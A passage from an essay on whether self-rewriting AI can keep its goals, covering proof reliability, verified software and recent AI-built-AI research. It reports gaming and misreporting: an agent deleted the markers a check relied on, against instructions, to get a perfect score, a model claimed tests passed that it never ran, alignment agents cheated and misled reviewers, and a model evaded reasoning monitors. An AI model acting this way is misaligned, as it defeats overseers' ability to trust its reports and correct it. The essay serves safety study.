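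This is some of the best evidence for Steinhardt's side. Whether it carries over to judging rewrites depends on where the sense comes from. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, suspected that it belongs to particular fields and that people acquire it through long experience there. He saw no comparable sense in risk assessment. If he is right, people may also lack one for judging rewrites, because nobody has long experience of approving minds cleverer than their own.

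Even in mathematics, a whole field's sense of what is true can be wrong. In the 1970s and 1980s, topologists found that certain unusual shapes exist in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. Many expected the pattern to continue and built many conjectures on it. Three mathematicians later proved that no such shapes exist in dimension 254 or above. After five successful rewrites, an agent might likewise wrongly expect the sixth to succeed.

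Errors can also survive close attention for a long time. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) discusses mistakes by leading mathematicians that others found only many years after publication. It also recounts an error found sooner, in a memoir in which Henri Poincaré claimed to prove that the solar system is stable. An editor queried parts of the memoir in December 1888, and a year later Poincaré admitted that the proof was invalid. By then the journal had printed the memoir and begun to distribute it.

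### A tiny risk and the argument for it

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such error rates imply for claims that a disaster is extremely unlikely. When a report gives the probability of a disaster as one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

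Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues thought 1 in 1,000 was optimistic. One analysis of biomedical journals had estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose.

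Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. An analysis for one American collider used an argument with around 30 steps to put the chance of a certain planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. Other researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that such accidents are rare, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so this was another flawed argument with a true conclusion.

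Physicists have sometimes claimed much more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking at Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument behind that figure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument left a one in a billion chance of disaster, the real figure would be about 10⁻¹³. That risk is still negligible, but it is 10²⁷ times larger than the one claimed.

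Ord and colleagues argued that uncertainty about an argument can raise a near-zero risk estimate much more than it can lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. They accepted that their own reasoning might be wrong, but in the first example, even a 90 per cent chance that they were mistaken would leave the probability at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. A separate argument for the same conclusion helps much more. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million.

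By this reasoning, no argument seems reliable enough to meet Fallenstein's demand for a risk of 1 in 100 billion per rewrite, but this is a bigger problem for informal judgement than for proof. Suppose an agent makes a billion rewrites and considers a new informal argument each time. With the figures from the first example, each rewrite carries a risk of about one in a million, so the agent should expect around a thousand failures. An agent that uses one fixed method of proof risks a flaw in the method only once, which was Yudkowsky's reason for preferring proof. It can never be as sure of a single rewrite as Fallenstein's figure demands, but it can still be confident about the whole series. This holds only while the method stays fixed, because each new version of the proof checker brings its own chance of a flaw.

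### What machine checking has achieved

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. His proof combined some 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but could not check all the calculations.

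Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent certainty, so he set out to write the whole proof in formal systems that a computer could verify. He and 21 co-authors finished in 2014 and published the result in 2017 as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. During the work, Hales and several of them published a list of corrections to the original text. The formal proof took more than a decade. It confirmed that the theorem was true, as the referees had thought, and removed the remaining doubt.

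Machine checking rules out steps that do not follow from earlier ones. A proof about software can still go wrong if the proof checker contains a bug, the formal statement differs from what people wanted, or the proof rests on false assumptions about the hardware and surrounding programs.

A test of compilers shows how much protection machine-checked proof still gives. A compiler translates a program from a language people write into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and ran the results. If two translations gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs. They also tested CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. They found mistranslations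 in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time.

They did find faults in CompCert that its proof did not rule out. Some were in an early stage of compilation that had no proof. Another arose because CompCert's formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the real processor could not carry out the instruction.

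*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports the same pattern in three such systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most came from mistaken assumptions about the unverified code that connected the systems to files and the network. A few were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

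Mistaken assumptions can be hard to notice even in a few lines of code. Ord and colleagues mention a standard routine for searching a sorted list that contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it. The routine finds the midpoint between two positions in the list by adding them and halving the sum. One could prove this method correct by assuming ordinary arithmetic, where whole numbers have no upper limit. But the routine's numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, so if the positions are 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, the sum is too large and comes out negative.

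Hardware can also fail at random. In a passage that Branwen quotes, Hales estimated that stray particles would cause about 40 memory errors during one 77-hour calculation that used 64 gigabytes of memory. Proof checkers are slow, which gives such errors more time to occur. Repeating a calculation is a good remedy. Mathematicians ran this one about five times and got identical results.

### Bugs in proof checkers

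Most proof checkers have a small core that approves every step, so people need to trust only the core. But cores have had bugs. In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau and colleagues (2020) noted that users of Coq, a widely used checker since renamed Rocq, had found about one critical bug a year. A critical bug makes it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

Such bugs have done little harm to mathematics, because a person trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to stumble on the odd construction that triggers one. But if an AI searches for anything the checker will accept, and a proposed rewrite is bad and has no genuine proof, the only "proof" it can find is one that exploits a bug. Christiano saw no attacker in ordinary AI design, but a powerful search for acceptable proofs can exploit bugs as an attacker would, even if nobody intends it.

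A proof checker can itself be verified. Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for the central part of Coq's logic and proved in Coq that it works correctly, but they had to assume that calculations in this logic always end. Proving this in Coq would have let Coq prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. Engineers have thus faced a problem related to the Löbian obstacle in practice, and they dealt with it much as people do, by trusting a system they could not prove sound from within.

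Abrahamsson and colleagues (2022) built Candle, a version of one of the checkers used for the Kepler proof, and verified it down to its machine code. Candle's correctness proof also needs an assumption stronger than the logic in which Candle checks proofs. This is a minor drawback for a project with a fixed checker, because people can examine the assumption once. It would become a problem for an agent that had to justify a new, stronger checker every time it rewrote itself.

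### What it would mean to keep a goal

In the successful proofs of the Kepler conjecture and CompCert, somebody could write the specification before anyone proved anything. The Kepler conjecture fits into a few lines that mathematicians can read and agree on. CompCert's theorem is longer because it has to define both the original language and the processor's instructions, but people already had a fairly clear idea of what each should do.

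Specifications can go wrong even for simple tasks. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting routine's output must be in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept the proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. People notice this omission quickly because they know what sorting is and can look at the result.

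CompCert comes close to what a self-modifying agent needs, since it replaces one program with another and proves that an important property, the program's behaviour, stays the same. But a successor that understands more should behave differently in pursuit of the same goal, so a theorem for such an agent would have to define the goal separately from the behaviour.

The simplest definition of preserving a goal is that the successor contains an exact copy of the code that scores outcomes. An AI that runs a hospital might score outcomes by the number of patients recorded as cured. The first version can raise this number only by treating people. Its successor has the same scoring code but is clever enough to alter the records. A proof that the successor maximises the same score would be valid even though the patients would go untreated.

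The designers could try to define the score in terms of the patients themselves. The first version might describe a patient by temperature, blood pressure and a few test results, while its successor describes the same patient by the state of billions of cells. The theorem would then need a rule for translating "healthy" from the old description into the new one. Many rules give the same results for every patient in the first version's data but different results for patients kept alive in ways the data doesn't cover. To choose among these rules, somebody has to define health in terms that apply to a description of the world nobody has invented yet.

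A definition based on what the designers would approve of, if they understood everything the successor does, avoids listing every case in advance. But the proof would then need a formal account of the designers' judgement and of how that judgement should change as they learn. A proof about a trained neural network faces a more basic obstacle, because training spreads the network's goals over billions of parameters and leaves no separate piece of code that a theorem could refer to.

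Engineers can specify narrower properties today. A theorem could state that no later version will change the monitoring code or use more than a fixed amount of memory, because these are facts about the program. Such guarantees would be useful, especially if they kept mistakes repairable, but they would not establish that the AI still has the goals its designers intended.

Ord and colleagues' formula applies to the specification as much as to the proof. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the definition of the goal omits something essential, nobody can be more than about 95 per cent sure that a verified successor will have the right goal, unless there is reason to think the omission would do no harm. Every later version would also share the error, because each would prove that it had kept the faulty definition and the checker would accept the proof.

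## What AI systems that help build AI show

In 2013, Steinhardt and Fallenstein had no AI system that could usefully rewrite itself, so they based their arguments on people, toy agents and ordinary software. Researchers have since built agents that edit their own code, and AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones.

### From proof to testing

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber described a self-rewriting program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its initial code and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing. Part of the program searches for a proof that a rewrite would be useful. As soon as it finds one, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof search.

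The proof also has to show that rewriting now is better than searching longer for another rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine would never get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. But the machine can only make rewrites whose benefit follows from its axioms. The Löbian obstacle limits these rewrites further, because much of a new version's value may come from proofs that version will find later.

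According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could feasibly build such a self-rewriting system until powerful agents based on large language models appeared. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then built one, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, that tries each change to itself and measures the result instead of first proving that the change will help. They considered such proofs impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for instance, may help the agent on one kind of project and hinder it on another.

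It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but gives every agent some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its program, which creates a new agent.
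3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks and moves the more promising agents on to larger tests, with up to 200 tasks on one benchmark.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports from open-source projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were ordinary engineering, such as an editing tool that could replace a short piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

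A score of 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance cannot explain a rise of 30 points. The gain also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19 per cent of the tasks with the first agent's program and 59.5 per cent with the best one. Gains carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

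SWE-bench is a weaker test than it seemed. Zhang and colleagues themselves thought its tasks were probably in the training data of many models, so those models might solve some of them from memory. The first and last agents used the same model, so memory alone does not explain the improvement, but better tools may have helped the model use what it had memorized. The gain on Polyglot is more convincing because that benchmark is less widely used and so less exposed to this problem.

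The archive makes testing a reasonable substitute for proof in this case. Two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always continued from the latest working agent, a bad change made later improvement harder. With the archive, a bad change wastes one iteration, and the system can return to any earlier agent. The agents cannot edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Almost every error can therefore be repaired, as it must be if an agent is to survive a long series of imperfect judgements.

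The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its tools and working methods, but the language model that proposes each change stays the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows less about an agent that changes its own judgement.

Other systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole family of descendants is. This is closer to what Fallenstein wanted an agent to judge, but the descendants are scored on programming, not on whether they have kept a goal.

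### A check that an agent disabled

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had not used. In one case it wrote that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to its record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, it was imitating a tool. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them all, it could earn up to one more point for using real tools throughout.

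The system ran for 150 iterations. One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found no imitations even though the agent had not solved the problem.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible. But even the hidden check depended on markers in a program that the agent could edit. A hurried reviewer might also take the change for routine tidying, because a comment in the new code described it as recording tool use in a "structured format instead of text markers".

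A search that selects for high scores will keep a change that disables the check if it finds one, even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone. Requiring proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with this score as its utility function could have correctly proved that removing the markers would raise it. The fault was in the specification, and people found it by looking at what the agent had changed.

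### How much of AI research AI now does

AI companies change the models themselves, and their current models do much of the work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that Anthropic added to its production codebase in May. Before February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits.

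The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with the latest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

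There are good reasons to treat such estimates cautiously. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. People who misjudge how much they will change may also misjudge a tool's effect on their work.

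By September, Anthropic had a broader measure, and said that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the research and development on its models. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, but not that it decides which tasks are worth doing. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the newspaper that for years people have used each generation of models to write code for the next, so on a loose definition, recursive self-improvement is not new.

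Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program faster without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as the speed-up in real training, because they depend on how inefficient the original program was.

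The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview had the better suggestion 64 per cent of the time. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the human choice was poor. In another 127 cases, where the human choice was already good, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If good and poor human choices were equally common, these rates would average 42 per cent, so the model would improve on the researcher's choice less than half the time.

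People also still approve the changes, though this is becoming harder. If engineers produce eight times as much code and have no more time to read it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude review every proposed change as well. Anthropic ran this review on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, all of which the people who wrote the code had missed. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy, warned in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers may become "rubber stamps".

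Two copies of Claude may share a misunderstanding, so using one model to both write and review code also has the problem that limited Christiano's voting scheme.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI research agents now have insider access to a company's code, data and models. Someone who took control of such an agent could subtly influence later systems. Bugs that only an attacker would look for are therefore a more realistic concern than they seemed to Christiano.

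Sarma and colleagues also found that, as of October 2026, no publicly known AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The leading companies do not systematically report how much of a model's improvement comes from an AI's ideas. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The companies choose what to measure and when to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how typical the published results are.

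So far, AI systems have not refused to help build AI in the way Salib predicted. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which is building Claude's successors. This is weak evidence against Salib, because his prediction concerns AIs that understand the danger to their own goals and can decide whether to continue. Anthropic considers a similar outcome possible. In one of its scenarios for the future, models are wise enough to stop development if they cannot solve alignment. In another, the rare faults of today's models become more frequent and less well understood as each model builds the next, which is the value drift that Fallenstein feared.

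### AI systems that correct other AI systems

A self-improving AI has to pass on good behaviour as well as ability. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents based on Claude worked on a closely related problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model performs worse than the strong model does when trained on correct answers, and the researchers measured how much of that gap could be closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

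In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave similar agents a more practical task. For each of ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to retrain a small model to misbehave less.

An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and an evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

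For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result).

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any one share does, so they could not succeed by doing very well on one benchmark while ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

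For each of the ten failures, the leading method improved the model's result on another benchmark that the agents never saw. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, they reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult conversations.

The comparison with people is less informative. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven. But the researchers submitted only 30 ideas in total and could not revise them after seeing results, while the agents' best score for each failure was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests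 they did not need an expert to choose their direction on problems this well defined.

Another AI system searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some agents did more than one of these. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But at a rate of 2.4 per cent, a search through 50 methods would include at least one attempt to cheat about 70 per cent of the time, if attempts are independent. The count includes only the cheating that the monitoring system recognised.

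In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some alignment training but not most of it. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not invent training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced about 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score on the Petri audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

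This is the closest real case to Christiano's picture, in which an agent improves a successor only slightly more capable than itself. It is encouraging that a weaker model could do so much with so few examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score that measured its success, so the 65 per cent figure probably overstates that success. The experiment covers only one step between two models, and people chose the failures, the audit and the rules for rejecting a solution. Sonnet 5 used training data to change another model and never edited its own reasoning algorithms, so this is not self-modification in Yudkowsky's narrow sense.

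Chen and colleagues list three ways the approach could fail as models improve. Some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Others may appear only after days of work, which would make alignment experiments slower than ability experiments. A more determined agent might also manipulate the evaluation.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes another danger, which can arise even if every agent is honest. Much alignment research addresses vague questions whose answers people cannot easily check. An AI could produce a persuasive safety assessment containing a serious mistake that neither people nor other AIs notice. People would then release an unsafe successor, believing they had made it safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, but people cannot easily check whether a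 successor will keep its goals once it is far more capable than its makers.

### Whether anyone can foresee the effects of a change

The agents in both experiments found good changes mainly by trying many and keeping the best. They could not reliably predict what a change would do. The Darwin Gödel Machine tried several versions of the same improvement to its editing tool, and their scores differed greatly. The two ancestors that looked worst led to its best agent.

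The effects of changing a model's training are harder to foresee, because they can extend to behaviour the change was not meant to affect. In 2025, researchers described emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task altered a model's behaviour broadly. Chen and colleagues also note that a method for training a model to behave consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has. They therefore had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures at once and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. This rule catches side effects on the ten measured failures, but not on behaviour outside them.

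Narrow tests are a poor warning of this. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvement did not carry over to new situations. In another trial, Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose more original methods, which did at least as well as the usual ones on the agents' own benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the more original approach was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing flattery. The benchmark scores had not shown this difference.

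Chen and colleagues propose training an AI to predict the result of an intervention before anyone runs it, and to predict the new failures of one generation of models from information about earlier generations. If this worked, it would supply some of the judgement that Christiano assumes in his argument.

Until then, much depends on watching a new model closely, as Fallenstein and Christiano both intended. Recent models are making that harder. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that this is the first model released outside the company to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The model performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of alignment, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports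 on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, so similar scores are weaker evidence that the new model is as safe as the old one. The findings concern one pair of models, and OpenAI noticed them, so its monitoring still works to some extent. But Fallenstein's 2014 plan required each version to see everything important in its successor's thinking for ten or twenty generations, and here that thinking became harder to see after only one.

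### Machine-checked proof becomes cheap

Fallenstein expected future AIs to turn ideas into long formal proofs without tiring, and this has started to happen in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

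The organisation that develops Lean and the one behind Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. These precautions address the risk that an AI might exploit a bug in a checker. As with Candle, some assumption remains, but a flaw in one checker alone would not have made the others accept an incorrect proof.

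Hales and his colleagues needed more than a decade to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Muehlhauser had doubted that verification could keep up with large systems, partly because of the human labour involved, and that objection is now much weaker. The AI was a trained neural network, not the purpose-built kind that Fallenstein had in mind. Such a system can produce enormous formal proofs without being easy to understand itself.

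People can rely on this proof without trusting Claude's judgement. The arrangement matches the one Rogers described, in which one agent searches for proofs and another checks them. It works without anyone fully understanding the argument, and the mathematician James Maynard observed in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet does. As of 2 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution.

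The checkers could settle the matter quickly because mathematicians had already agreed on what the proof had to show. Mathlib contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to keep its goals, and being able to write 17 million lines of proof does not provide one.

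If proofs took little effort to produce, they could still make the software around an AI model safer. A proof that no rewrite could alter the code that records tool use would have stopped the agent from removing its markers. Blocking edits would have worked as well for a few lines of code, but proof becomes useful when many parts of a large system could affect the record indirectly. Proving that the agent never invents a tool's output is much harder, because that happens inside the trained network. Anthropic's account of how it checks the code that Claude writes describes testing and review, and the 80 per cent figure does not measure how much of that code has been proved correct.
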